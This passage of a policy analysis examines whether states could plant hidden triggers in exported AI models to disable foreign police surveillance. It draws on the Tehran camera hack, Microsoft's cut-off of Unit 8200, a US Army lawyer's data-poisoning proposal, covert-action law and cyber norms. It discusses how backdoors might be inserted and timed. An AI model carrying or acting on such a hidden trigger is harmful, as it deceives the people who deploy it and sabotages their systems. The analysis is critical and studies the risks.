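The total loss depends heavily on ordinary businesses, because there are so many of them. If only 5 percent of them left after proof of a trigger, the company would lose about 27 percent of its sales instead of 37. That might happen if its models were much cheaper than the alternatives and customers believed that only foreign police forces were at risk. If half of the businesses left, the company would lose about 57 percent.

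The exposure cost in the timing model also has to include losses at the supplier state's other AI companies. The American proposals would cover all Chinese models, including those from firms that nobody has accused of anything. If investigators found an American trigger in one company's model, foreign governments might reasonably wonder whether Washington had asked that company's competitors for the same thing.

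If a state hid a trigger aimed at surveillance or censorship, the customers most likely to leave would be the police forces and censors it wanted to reach. They work for governments, so even a small scandal could close this market to the supplier while most of its commercial sales continued. The state would lose its chance to plant another trigger, and the company would lose some of its most security-conscious customers but not necessarily much money.

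An exporter may also lose some sales to suspicion alone, even if its model has no trigger. In the example, suspicion reduces an innocent company's sales by about 11 percent. Proof of a trigger would increase a suspected company's loss by only about 26 percentage points. A supplier that much of the world already distrusts therefore has less to lose by planting a trigger, although it also has fewer foreign governments to target.

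### Doubt with no trigger behind it

A supplier state might get some of the benefit of a trigger without planting one. An adopter that believes its cameras could fail may delay a purchase, run every image through a second network or have officers recheck the results. The supplier also avoids the risk that someone will find the trigger or that retraining will remove it.

However, doubt slows an adopter only until it finds a replacement. Alibaba already had Qoder, and China had Huawei's chips, which were worse than Nvidia's best but good enough for many purposes. Replacing chips or a whole camera network takes much longer than replacing a language model. But an adopter might keep the suspect system running until the new one is ready. Doubt would then cost it money but leave few gaps in its surveillance.

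Which models the adopter uses next depends on its size. China can use its own. Cuba or Belarus probably could not build comparable ones, and if they distrusted American models they would turn to Chinese ones, which many of their citizens already use. For Washington, this would be worse than doing nothing, because an American company would lose a user to a rival and the police would soon have a working system again.

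In the H20 affair, doubts that the United States had caused about its own chips worked against it. American lawmakers wanted to track Nvidia's chips to control where they went. Their proposal gave the Chinese regulator an argument against buying the chips at all, and made Lutnick's hope of keeping Chinese developers dependent on American technology less realistic. China might have turned to domestic suppliers anyway, but the proposal made that decision easier to defend.

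A state has more reason to cast doubt on a rival's exports than on its own. If the United States persuaded a government that Chinese cameras were unsafe, American companies might win the contract. But the governments Washington would most like to slow down are the least likely to believe its warnings. Likewise, Chinese companies are more likely than American ones to believe China's warnings about Claude Code. A finding by a researcher with no stake in either country's sales would be more persuasive, but a state can't produce one on demand.

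Doubt could also hurt people living under the surveillance. Police who distrust their cameras may rely more on informers and detain people in larger groups, or they may check each match and make fewer wrongful arrests. The outcome would depend on the police force, and none of the three cases provides evidence on it.

A state that has planted a trigger should want the adopter to feel safe, because a worried adopter is more likely to retrain the model, compare it with a second one or replace it. If the state sees the adopter becoming nervous, it has a reason to use the trigger early, as Israel did with the pagers. Public accusations against other suppliers could have the same effect, even if all are false.

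## Tehran's cameras and Microsoft's cut-off of Unit 8200: spying or refusing service instead

A state can act against another government's surveillance without a planted trigger. It can break into the system and watch through it, as Israel reportedly did with the street cameras in Tehran. A supplier can also openly refuse to serve the customer, as Microsoft did in 2025 when it cut off some services to Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. A supplier state has little reason to accept the risks of a trigger if either option would serve it just as well.

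### How Israel reportedly used the cameras

Iran installed tens of thousands of cameras in Tehran in response to waves of protests. It also uses facial recognition on subway cameras to identify women who break the headscarf law.

On 28 February 2026, at the start of a joint American and Israeli attack, an Israeli air strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in his compound in Tehran. According to a Financial Times report, which The Irish Times ran as *Years of surveillance, minutes of execution* (2026), Israel had hacked nearly all of the city's traffic cameras years earlier and was sending the images to servers in Israel. One camera showed where the bodyguards of senior officials parked their own cars. Israeli software helped build files listing the guards' addresses, working hours, routes to work and the officials they usually protected.

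These claims come from anonymous sources. The Financial Times cites two people familiar with the matter. Kang and Mednick (2026), in the Associated Press report *Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent*, cite an intelligence official who knew about the operation and another person who had been briefed on it. The two reports match closely, including on the detail of the parked cars, but they may share a source, so the second adds less support than it seems to. The Israeli prime minister's office did not respond to the Associated Press.

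The cameras were also only one of hundreds of intelligence sources. The Financial Times reports that the CIA had more concrete information, from a human source, about the meeting Khamenei was holding that morning. A former Israeli security official told the Associated Press that cameras matter because they let officers confirm someone's identity before deciding to strike.

### Watching or blinding

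Israel could watch Tehran through the cameras only while they worked, and it seems to have acted on what it saw more than once. According to Iranian lawmakers and an Israeli documentary, Israel used the cameras in June 2025 to find and bomb a meeting of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, injuring President Masoud Pezeshkian. The cameras helped Israel again eight months later. In the timing model's terms, this kind of spying had high stealth because using the access did not end it.

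Breaking Tehran's cameras would probably have ended the spying done through them. Maschmeyer argues that an attacker can lose valuable information by disrupting a system. That risk gives an intelligence service a reason to oppose sabotage that soldiers or diplomats might want, though nobody has reported such a dispute over the cameras.

The strength of that objection depends on how long the access would otherwise last. As an illustration, an agency with a 95 percent chance each month of keeping its access can expect about 20 months of footage. A breakdown that was certain to end the access would have to be worth more than that footage. If the monthly chance is only 80 percent, the agency can expect about five months, and a much smaller benefit would justify the breakdown. An agency that fears it is about to lose access may therefore suddenly favour sabotage.

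Selective blindness conflicts less with spying. By the Financial Times's account, Israel copied the images and analysed them itself. If a trigger had made Iran's face-matching software miss ten Israeli agents, Israel would still have received the video, and its own software could still have recognised everyone in it. However, some newer cameras convert faces into digital representations and send these along with the video, according to Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran*. A spy who relied on those representations instead of the pictures might miss the same people as the police.

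Israel did not have to be Iran's supplier to get this access. Because of sanctions, Iran often relies on Chinese-made electronics, older systems and pirated software, which are easier to attack. Matt Brown, a security researcher interviewed by Scientific American, suspects the cameras were on a private network. Such networks are hard to get into, but the cameras on them often have no passwords because their designers assumed no intruder would reach them. An intelligence agency can also buy the same camera models and examine them for flaws.

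An intruder with that much access might be able to switch the cameras off without a trigger. A trigger in the face-matching model would help only if the attacking state could not get into the network, or if it wanted a failure less obvious than a blank screen.

### Why Iran kept cameras it knew were unsafe

Iran had several warnings that its cameras were insecure. In 2021 an exile group published footage of abuses in Tehran's Evin prison. The next year another group claimed to have hacked more than 5,000 cameras around the city, and released gigabytes of footage and internal data. In September 2025 Mahmoud Nabavian, deputy chairman of the Iranian parliament's national security committee, told Iranian media that all the cameras at the city's intersections were in Israel's hands. Israel was reportedly still using them five months later.

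It is unclear how Iran responded to the warnings. It may have secured some cameras and missed others, since engineers could not learn from a politician's statement which ones to fix. Replacing the whole network would also have been slow and expensive for a country under sanctions. The government also had protests to suppress, including the nationwide demonstrations of January 2026, and as far as anyone knows, the police could still use the cameras.

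The Tehran case suggests that a poor or isolated state may be stuck with a compromised system for months after learning of the compromise, so the supplier state might be able to use a hidden trigger again.

Iran's police could tolerate Israeli spying more easily than cameras that failed to recognise people. A trigger that stopped the system from recognising people would remove the police's reason for keeping it. Software is also easier to replace than tens of thousands of cameras, and an adopter that could not replace its model immediately could run a second one alongside it.

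Khamenei's death has made other governments more careful. Muhanad Seloom of the Doha Institute for Graduate Studies told the Associated Press that Gulf officials had only recently realised that street cameras could help an enemy choose targets, and that there was now "alarm all over". Officials who are securing a camera network for this reason may also look more closely at the AI models that run on it, which would make any trigger already in those models less likely to survive.

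### The phone masts near the compound

The Financial Times also reports that Israel disrupted single components of about a dozen mobile phone masts near Khamenei's compound. Anyone who called a phone there would have found it busy, so his guards could not receive a warning. The newspaper does not give its source for this, and the Associated Press report does not mention it.

If the report is right, this was a small, timed failure. There is no sign that it involved an AI model or a flaw planted by a supplier, but the circumstances were close to ideal for a trigger. The failure had to cover only one neighbourhood for a short time, and the attackers chose the moment and knew which messages they wanted to stop. Busy tones are also common, so the guards may not have realised that anything was wrong.

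Israel had little reason to worry about exposure, because the bombs would reveal who was responsible anyway. It also had no need to break the whole phone network, which it had penetrated deeply and used for intelligence. The Financial Times says some details of the operation may stay secret because Israel is still using the same sources and methods to find other targets. By disabling only a few components, Israel may have kept the sabotage from interfering much with its spying.

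A failure meant to help a protest would be much harder to use well, because the state that caused it would control neither the crowd nor the government's response. That state would probably not be at war with the adopter, so it would have more trade and diplomatic ties to lose if investigators traced the failure back to it.

The masts therefore support Healey's view that hacking is most useful when it assists another operation. A trigger seems better used to cause a short failure that helps a few people escape or cross a checkpoint than to start a mass movement. However, a state relying on a trigger would need to be sure that it still worked, whereas a state already inside the phone network could check.

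### Microsoft and the recorded calls

Unit 8200, roughly Israel's equivalent of the NSA, contributed to the intelligence on Tehran and was the customer in the Microsoft case. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language Local Call published a joint investigation into the unit's use of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* describes how the unit had used Azure to store recordings of millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank.

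The reporters interviewed 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence and obtained leaked company documents. Before the project, Unit 8200 could store the calls of tens of thousands of suspects on its own servers. With Azure, it aimed to store "a million calls an hour". By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though the documents did not show how much belonged to the unit.

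Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan deadly air strikes in Gaza, and that the recordings often led to arrests in the West Bank. Several others said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. Microsoft said it had not known that anyone was using its services to monitor civilians. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data.

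An earlier review had found no breach of Microsoft's terms. On 15 August, Microsoft (2025) announced a new review and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to carry it out. On 25 September, the company's president, Brad Smith (2025), told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. He said the company did not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report.

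Microsoft had reached this conclusion without examining the recordings. To protect customers' privacy, it had reviewed only its own business records, such as accounts, emails and internal documents. Smith thanked the Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft could not see. Even a hosting company may not know what its customers are doing if it keeps its promise not to read their data.

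Microsoft acted 50 days after the investigation appeared in August. *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) reports that Unit 8200 seems to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the investigation's publication. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon Web Services. A longer version of the article in the Irish Examiner puts the collection at up to 8,000 terabytes. Moving that much in ten days would take a steady 74 gigabits per second, which a large intelligence agency might manage but many smaller governments could not.

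Israeli military officials said the army had lost no operational capability because the unit had expected the decision and backed up its data (Berger, 2025, *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*). They had reason to play down the damage. The unit also lost access to some of Microsoft's AI services, and nobody outside seems to know how quickly it replaced them.

### What stayed in place

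Davies and Abraham describe Microsoft's decision as the first known case of an American technology company withdrawing services from the Israeli military since the war in Gaza began. The decision affected only part of Microsoft's business with the military. In June 2026, when the inquiry ended, Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* confirmed that the company still supplied the defence ministry with software, cloud services and AI services, including translation. Microsoft also continued to help protect Israel from cyberattacks.

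Critics wanted Microsoft to go further. Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) calls the decision an important first step and asks the company to re-examine all its contracts with Israeli authorities. The digital rights group EFF pointed out that the law firm running the new review had also worked on the earlier one. EFF also urged Google and Amazon to take at least the same step, but neither had given it a substantive answer. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) notes that the inquiry could not establish exactly what the stored data contained or how the military had used it, because nobody examined the data.

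The dispute continued on 7 December 2026, when two advocacy groups asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Microsoft's role in an app that Palestinians must use to request Israeli permits for work, medical care or family visits. Federalna's *Grupe za ljudska prava optužuju Microsoft da omogućava izraelski nadzor Palestinaca* (2026) reports their claim that Microsoft's Dutch servers handle some of the app's tracking and login functions. Microsoft said it took the allegations seriously and would answer any questions from regulators.

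The cut-off may cost Microsoft a good deal of business. In 2023 the company expected the partnership with Unit 8200 to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. The Decoder, citing the Israeli newspaper Globes, reports that the defence ministry has since moved much of its cloud computing to Amazon and Google and wants a smaller contract with Microsoft. There seem to be no public figures on whether customers in other countries left because of the decision.

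### Open refusal compared with a planted trigger

Microsoft made the decision itself, under pressure from employees and investors, and there is no public sign that Washington ordered it. A supplier state wanting the same result would have to persuade its companies or use export controls, as the United States did with Nvidia's H20 chip. The table compares a host openly refusing service with a trigger hidden in a model.

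| | Open refusal | Planted trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legality | Usually lawful if the contract bans the use | Deceives the buyer and probably breaks both the contract and the adopter's laws |
| Speed | Immediate once the supplier decides, but the decision may take weeks | Immediate if the signal arrives and the trigger still works |
| Repeatability | Works as long as the customer depends on the service | May work only once |
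| Buyer's ability to switch | May have time to copy its data and find another supplier | Has no warning, but can switch after the failure |
| Other customers | Can read the rules and judge whether they are at risk | Have reason to suspect every model from the same supplier |

Microsoft took longer to decide to disable Unit 8200's services than to disable them. If it had acted on the day of the Guardian's report, it might have cut off Unit 8200 before the unit moved its data. But it would have acted on unchecked allegations, and other customers might have feared losing their own services after a bad news story. According to its later summary, Microsoft also gave the defence ministry a chance to show that its use of the services complied with the rules, a step that a state using a hidden trigger would have to skip.

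A buyer can sometimes reduce the risk that a supplier will cut off service. In 2022 Israel's Justice Ministry warned that European laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel. Unit 8200 went ahead with Microsoft anyway. Amazon and Google had agreed to build data centres inside Israel under a government contract called Nimbus, partly to keep official data beyond the reach of foreign regulators. A buyer cannot negotiate protection against a trigger it doesn't know about, though it can reduce the risk by inspecting or retraining the model.

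Refusing service is much less effective when a competitor is ready to take the customer. If Microsoft, Amazon and Google had all refused, Unit 8200 would have had to find another host or build its own storage. It is unclear how hard that would have been. Some sources told +972 Magazine that military servers alone could not hold so much data, while another said that buying servers would have been much cheaper than using Microsoft's. A trigger can work without agreement among competitors, because it can cause a failure before the adopter starts looking for a replacement.

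How much a supplier achieves by refusing service depends on its aim. Microsoft's cut-off probably did little to stop Israel from monitoring Palestinian calls. It did more to end Microsoft's own part in the monitoring, although critics say the company is still involved in other ways. Taking part can also have legal consequences. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland* describes a complaint by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which alleges that processing the calls facilitated war crimes. A company that kept supplying a surveillance system because it contained a secret trigger would still be helping to run that system until the trigger made it fail, and it could not publicly explain why it had kept supplying it.

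Open refusal also influences other buyers. Once a company has enforced a ban on mass surveillance, governments know it might do so again, and some may limit what they store with it. Berger expects that if such cut-offs became common, security agencies might avoid using private companies, especially foreign ones, for sensitive work. Suppliers would then have less influence over those agencies, but everyone would still know what the company had done and why.

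### Why refusal is weak after a download

Microsoft could disable the services because they ran on its own computers. A company can't cut off access to a model that the adopter has already downloaded. It can declare that the adopter has broken the licence, but the model will keep working, and a police force is unlikely to delete it just because a foreign company objects. OpenAI faced a similar limit with the monitoring tool built around Llama.

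The company can still withhold maintenance and newer versions. This would matter most to an adopter with few engineers, which might struggle to fix faults or adapt the model to new slang. It would matter less for face recognition, because a model that matches faces well today will probably still be useful next year. The adopter can also retrain the old model or download a newer one from another supplier.

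Public refusals by cloud companies could encourage governments to download models rather than use cloud services. A police force that knew Microsoft had cut off Unit 8200 might prefer a model on its own servers, which no foreign company could disable remotely. A supplier state that wanted to interfere would then have to plant a trigger before release or break into the network. But a police force that switched for fear of a cut-off would also be more likely than most to inspect the model, retrain it or choose a domestic one.

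## A 2025 proposal to poison adversaries' AI: who would have to agree, and what the rules say

No government has publicly adopted a policy of planting triggers in AI models, but a US Army lawyer has proposed something close to it. In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, published by the Lieber Institute in June 2025, Major Aaron Conti argues that American agencies should secretly corrupt the data from which rival armies' AI systems learn, a technique known as data poisoning. The article gives only Conti's own views, and the institute, which is part of the US military academy at West Point, does not endorse the articles it publishes.

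### Conti's argument

Conti's main example is an enemy drone that has learned to misidentify American vehicles. He argues that poisoning takes few resources to carry out and many to detect, and that it could begin in peacetime. It could also work indirectly, because commanders who no longer trusted their AI might go back to slower human decisions. He calls a stealthy backdoor "the ultimate goal", since it would last longest in the enemy's models.

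He thinks the surest way to plant one would be through an engineer inside the rival's own AI programme, though this would also be the hardest and riskiest. He reports no experiments. He accepts that corrupted data can make misidentification more likely but can't guarantee it, which fits the laboratory finding that many triggers work some of the time after retraining.

Conti also concedes several risks. China and Russia are developing ways to check training data and detect odd behaviour. They could poison American systems in return, and he considers the United States particularly vulnerable because its military relies on open-source, commercial and foreign data. An adversary might keep using a corrupted system and blame the United States if the system killed civilians. Such operations could also erode trust in AI around the world. Conti thinks protecting American troops justifies this loss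 of trust, but he does not estimate how large it would be.

### How a defender sees it

A government that depends on other people's models is likely to see the same technique as a threat. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, describes dormant poisoning as an asset that an attacker puts in place before a conflict. When a poisoned model fails in a crisis, the failure looks like an ordinary error, so the attacker can deny responsibility. Hershkovitz sees a "deterrence deficit" because a defender can't threaten to punish tampering it hasn't noticed. Suspicion alone can also do damage if it leads officials to overrule or abandon their AI tools.

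Scanners have found many of the simpler kinds of trigger, so the memorandum overstates its case when it describes triggers as undetectable in peacetime. None of its four main cases involves a hidden trigger in an exported model. They include a chatbot that users corrupted and a Russian-linked network that puts propaganda where AI developers may collect it. Hershkovitz also cites Conti for several claims about military consequences, so the two works do not independently confirm each other.

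Secrecy also limits the attacker, because a supplier state can't threaten to use a trigger without revealing that it exists. So the trigger can't serve as a deterrent, and its only value lies in what using it would achieve. Hershkovitz advises governments to assume that some poisoning will occur, trace where their data and models came from, and practise working when AI is unreliable. An adopter that followed this advice would have a better chance of finding a trigger before it was activated, and would lose less if it was.

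### What changes with a police system and a commercial model

Conti wants planners to follow the principles of the law of armed conflict even in peacetime, when the law does not require it. That means aiming only at military systems, sparing those that support civilian infrastructure, and expecting a concrete military advantage. A city's camera network would usually fail this test, because the cameras that follow dissidents also help police find stolen cars and missing children. In wartime, cameras that track foreign soldiers or agents might count as a military target, but a filter that civilians run to delete posts about a protest would be much harder to justify as one.

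His answer to the concern about lost trust in AI is also weaker here. He weighs that loss against the lives of American troops, whereas helping foreign protesters might save lives or, if the government cut off the network in response, lead to deaths.

Whose model is corrupted makes a bigger difference. Conti proposes corrupting a rival's own models, which need not involve an American company. Putting a trigger in an exported American model would normally require the maker's help, and the US government would be tampering with a product that Americans and their allies also use.

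### The president and Congress

Conti's legal basis is the American law on covert action. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* defines covert action as government activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while concealing the government's role. Disrupting a foreign censor would fit that definition. The Congressional Research Service (2019) notes that the rules cover cyber capabilities used in a covert action.

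The president would first have to sign a finding, a written decision that the operation supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The finding must state whether any outside party will play a significant part in the operation. The president cannot approve an operation retroactively, so he or she would probably have to sign before the company released the model, perhaps years before anyone knew whether the trigger would be useful.

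The president must normally inform the House and Senate intelligence committees before the operation begins. In extraordinary circumstances the president may show the finding only to eight congressional leaders, but the other committee members still receive a general description. After 180 days the president must either give those members access to the finding or explain again in writing why not. The law also allows for cases where the president informs the committees only afterwards, but the president must then do so "in a timely fashion" and give reasons for the delay.

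Setting off the trigger would probably require a second notice. The law requires one for any significant undertaking under an existing finding, and the president has to consider whether the undertaking risks lives or could seriously damage diplomatic relations. A different president might be in office by then, and could decide not to use the trigger but could not remove it from copies that people had already downloaded.

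A finding also cannot authorise anything that violates the Constitution or a US statute. This could be a serious obstacle if American customers received the same weights, because hiding the trigger from them might break laws against deceptive business practices. The law forbids covert action intended to influence American politics or public opinion, but a trigger aimed at a foreign filter would probably not break this ban, because it depends on intent.

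The Pentagon might claim that it could plant a trigger on its own authority, without a finding. The definition of covert action excludes traditional military activities, and since 2018 American law has counted secret military operations in cyberspace among them. The Pentagon would still have to tell the armed services committees about its most sensitive cyber operations. Its claim would be more plausible for an enemy's air defences than for a commercial product that a foreign police force had bought.

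### Whether the company would agree

The simplest arrangement is for the state to pay the AI company, as the NSA reportedly paid RSA to use Dual EC. The company would have to weigh the payment against the exports it could lose if somebody found the trigger.

If the company refused, the government could try to force it. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted the military to be able to use Anthropic's Claude models without the company's restrictions. He threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private companies' work for national defence, and to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). Anthropic refused, and three days later President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its tools, as Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic*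 (2026) reports. The dispute was about military use of the models, not a trigger, but it shows that an American AI company can refuse the Pentagon and can lose federal business as a result.

Forcing a company to retrain a model would be legally harder than forcing it to drop restrictions. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that a retrained model looks more like a new product, which the law does not clearly let the government demand. The government could reply that the law's definition of services includes developing critical technology. Rozenshtein says courts might not accept this, because they expect Congress to authorise measures of great importance clearly. Adding a hidden trigger would require this kind of retraining and would deliberately make the product worse.

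A 2016 dispute left a similar question open. The FBI wanted Apple to weaken the security of an iPhone that had belonged to a gunman. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after buying a tool from another company. According to the law firm Jones Walker, no court has settled whether the law the FBI relied on can force a company to change the security of its own product. Under American surveillance law, the government can compel communications companies to help collect intelligence, but a trigger that only causes a failure does not collect any.

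Compelling a company to cooperate would also risk exposing the secret, because a company that goes to court has to tell its lawyers and a judge, and even a sealed case leaves records. The government could instead secretly add poisoned data to the company's training material, but tampering with an American firm's product this way would also raise legal problems. The company might also filter the data out, or discover the trigger and publish it.

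### How many people would know

Each additional participant might talk, make a mistake or work for a foreign intelligence service. Even someone who doesn't know the signal could do serious damage. If a legislator revealed only that a certain company's model contained a trigger, the adopter could stop using the model.

The risk of a leak rises quickly with the number of people who know the secret. If each person has a 0.5 percent chance a year of giving it away, the yearly chance that at least one does is about 5 percent for ten people and about 22 percent for fifty. In the die example with an exposure cost of 5, a yearly discovery risk of 5 percent was enough to reduce the best achievable value of a trigger to zero. Ten is a low number for an operation that needs a president, intelligence officials, eight legislators, company executives and the engineers who train the model.

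The number of people who know the secret also grows, because those who change jobs still know it. If ten people know at first and two more learn it each year, the chance of a leak within five years is about 30 percent, compared with 22 percent if the group stays at ten. These figures assume everyone is equally likely to talk, but an engineer who thinks the operation is wrong may be far more likely to talk than an intelligence officer who proposed it.

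Many people at an AI company are not used to keeping state secrets, and some would have strong views about a hidden trigger. Hegseth's threats to Anthropic reached the press on the day he made them, but that is weak evidence of how well either side would guard an intelligence secret, because neither had treated the dispute as one.

Telling fewer people makes a leak less likely, but it also makes it less likely that someone will notice a bad plan. The eight legislators, for example, might ask which allies use the model, or what would happen to the people it hides if the adopter found out.

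### How China could direct a company

China's government would face fewer formal obstacles. Its National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work and keep it secret. Huawei, supported by a Chinese law firm, has argued that no Chinese law lets the government order a company to plant a backdoor. Even if that reading is correct, a company would find it very hard to enforce against the government, because Chinese courts do not provide the protection that an American company could seek. The government also has no independent legislature to notify.

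This removes some of the people who could leak or object, but the Chinese company would still need engineers to plant and test the trigger, and some of them might later work abroad. Foreign customers also know about the law, so they have less reason to believe a Chinese company's denial.

### Applying the rules for software flaws

American agencies often find software flaws that the maker does not know about. Officials from across the government then decide whether to tell the maker, so it can fix the flaw, or keep the flaw secret for spying and other operations. They do this through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, and the government published its current rules in 2017.

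The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, an international group of experts convened by two research institutes, wants every state to have such a process. Its *Norm Package Singapore* (2018) recommends disclosure as the default and lists what officials should weigh, including the security of users, the value to police and national security, and the diplomatic and commercial consequences. The table applies these criteria to a flaw an agency has found and to two kinds of planted trigger.

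| | Flaw found in foreign camera software | Trigger in a published American model | Trigger in one customer's copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users at risk | Mostly foreign | Americans and allies too | Only the customer |
| Value to the state | May provide footage | Causes a failure, if the target uses the model | Causes a failure in a known target |
| Diplomatic harm if exposed | Limited, because many states exploit such flaws | Serious, including with allies | Serious, mostly with the customer |
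| Commercial harm if exposed | Mostly to the foreign maker | To the American maker and its competitors at home | To the seller, and perhaps to other American suppliers |

By these criteria, officials would have good reason to reject a trigger in a published model. They might well keep the discovered flaw, particularly because intelligence services value the kind of access Israel reportedly had to Tehran's cameras. A trigger in one customer's copy falls somewhere between these two cases.

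The process is for flaws that agencies discover, so it would probably not cover one that they had planted. It would also work badly for a planted trigger, because it depends on the government being able to change its mind. Officials review the flaws they have kept secret and can report one to the product's maker years later without admitting wrongdoing, but reporting their own trigger would mean confessing to sabotage. They would therefore have to apply the criteria before planting it.

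### The norms against hidden functions and tampering

In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed on 11 norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. One is that states should protect the supply chain, so that users can trust the products they buy, and try to prevent the use of "harmful hidden functions". A 2021 expert report to the UN says these functions include backdoors and suggests that states prohibit anyone from introducing them into products.

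A planted trigger in an exported model is close to what this norm describes, but the norm has no legal force. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes all 11 norms as voluntary and non-binding, though it notes that diplomats still confuse them with binding rules. States reaffirmed the norms in the *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* and agreed to create a permanent forum for the subject, the Global Mechanism. A second UNIDIR (2026) paper calls the forum perhaps the most significant result of the OEWG talks.

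In 2018, the Global Commission proposed a more specific norm that neither states nor companies should tamper with products in development or production, or let others do so, if this might substantially impair the stability of cyberspace. The commission recognises that a backdoor may lie unused for some time before anyone activates it. It also tells companies to reject any state's attempt to compromise their products. But it exempts targeted tampering with a small number of devices, such as for military espionage.

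A trigger in a popular open-weight model would probably breach this norm, because it would affect a whole product line, but a trigger in a copy for one police force might not. Global Partners Digital (2019), which campaigns for human rights online, wanted the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace to drop the condition about stability, because the condition risked making the creation of some vulnerabilities look legitimate. The commission kept it in its final list of norms. That list has even less official standing than the UN's, since no government has to accept it. The commission's *Advancing Cyberstability* warns that norms have little effect if those who break them face no consequences.

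### The argument from human rights

A supplier state could answer that a function letting dissidents pass a camera is hidden but not harmful. The UN norms give this some support, since under one of them states should respect human rights online. According to the UN report, arbitrary or unlawful mass surveillance can be especially damaging to privacy. If the adopter is breaking its own obligations, it is in a weak position to complain about interference with the equipment it uses to break them.

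But nothing in the norms lets one state enforce another's obligations by sabotage. The same report repeats the principle of non-intervention, a binding rule of law that forbids states to interfere in one another's internal affairs, including by digital means. Lawyers disagree about how coercive an operation has to be to break it. Disabling a police system during an uprising would be a much clearer violation than hiding one person from a camera. The norms also leave each state to decide what counts as its critical infrastructure, so the adopter could declare that its camera network qualifies and then appeal to another norm against damaging such infrastructure.

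International law sometimes allows a state to respond to another state's wrong with a countermeasure, an act that would otherwise be unlawful. Except in urgent cases, the responding state must normally first call on the other state to stop and give notice of the countermeasure. A secret trigger fits these rules poorly, because the supplier plants it before knowing what wrong it will answer, and cannot give notice without losing the trigger. It is also unsettled whether a state can take countermeasures when another state abuses its own citizens.

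The human rights argument is therefore stronger as a moral defence than as a legal one, and any state can use it. China could plant a trigger in a camera system it sold to an American city and say it was protecting protesters from the police.

### Serving the police until the trigger is used

The moral defence also has a problem, because the supplier has to provide a model that works. Police would soon stop using one that found nobody. Until somebody sets off the trigger, the model will match dissidents' faces and delete banned posts as well as any other model, and the plan will do nothing for the people arrested in that time. If retraining erases the trigger first, the supplier will only have helped the police.

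The usual reply is that the adopter would otherwise have bought another model. If so, the supplier is responsible only for the difference between its model and the next best one. For example, if its model leads to 1,000 political arrests a year and a rival's would have led to 950, the supplier's model adds 200 arrests over four years. If the trigger would save 500 people from arrest but has only a 20 percent chance of still working when it is needed, it saves 100 people on average, and the plan does more harm than good. If the rival's model would have led to 975 arrests a year, the harm and the benefit would be equal.

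The reply is therefore strong when the models are nearly interchangeable, as many language models are. But an adopter presumably had a reason to choose the supplier's model, and even if that reason was only a lower price, the savings leave more money for other police work. The reply also leaves out responsibility. Many people would refuse to build a tool for political arrests even if they were sure that somebody else would build it instead.

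It also assumes that planting the trigger does not change what the supplier state does. But a state that has planted a trigger in a model wants its target to adopt that model. It might relax export controls, lower the price or have its diplomats recommend the model, and a police force might then get a better system than it could otherwise have bought. Officials who would normally try to stop the sale would have a reason to encourage it.

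This objection is weakest for open-weight models. If a company would have published the same model anyway, adding a trigger gives the police nothing they wouldn't already have had, but it also puts the trigger in everyone else's copy. Selling a special copy to one police force spares other users and comes closer to what the Global Commission would tolerate, but the supplier then has to equip that police force directly.
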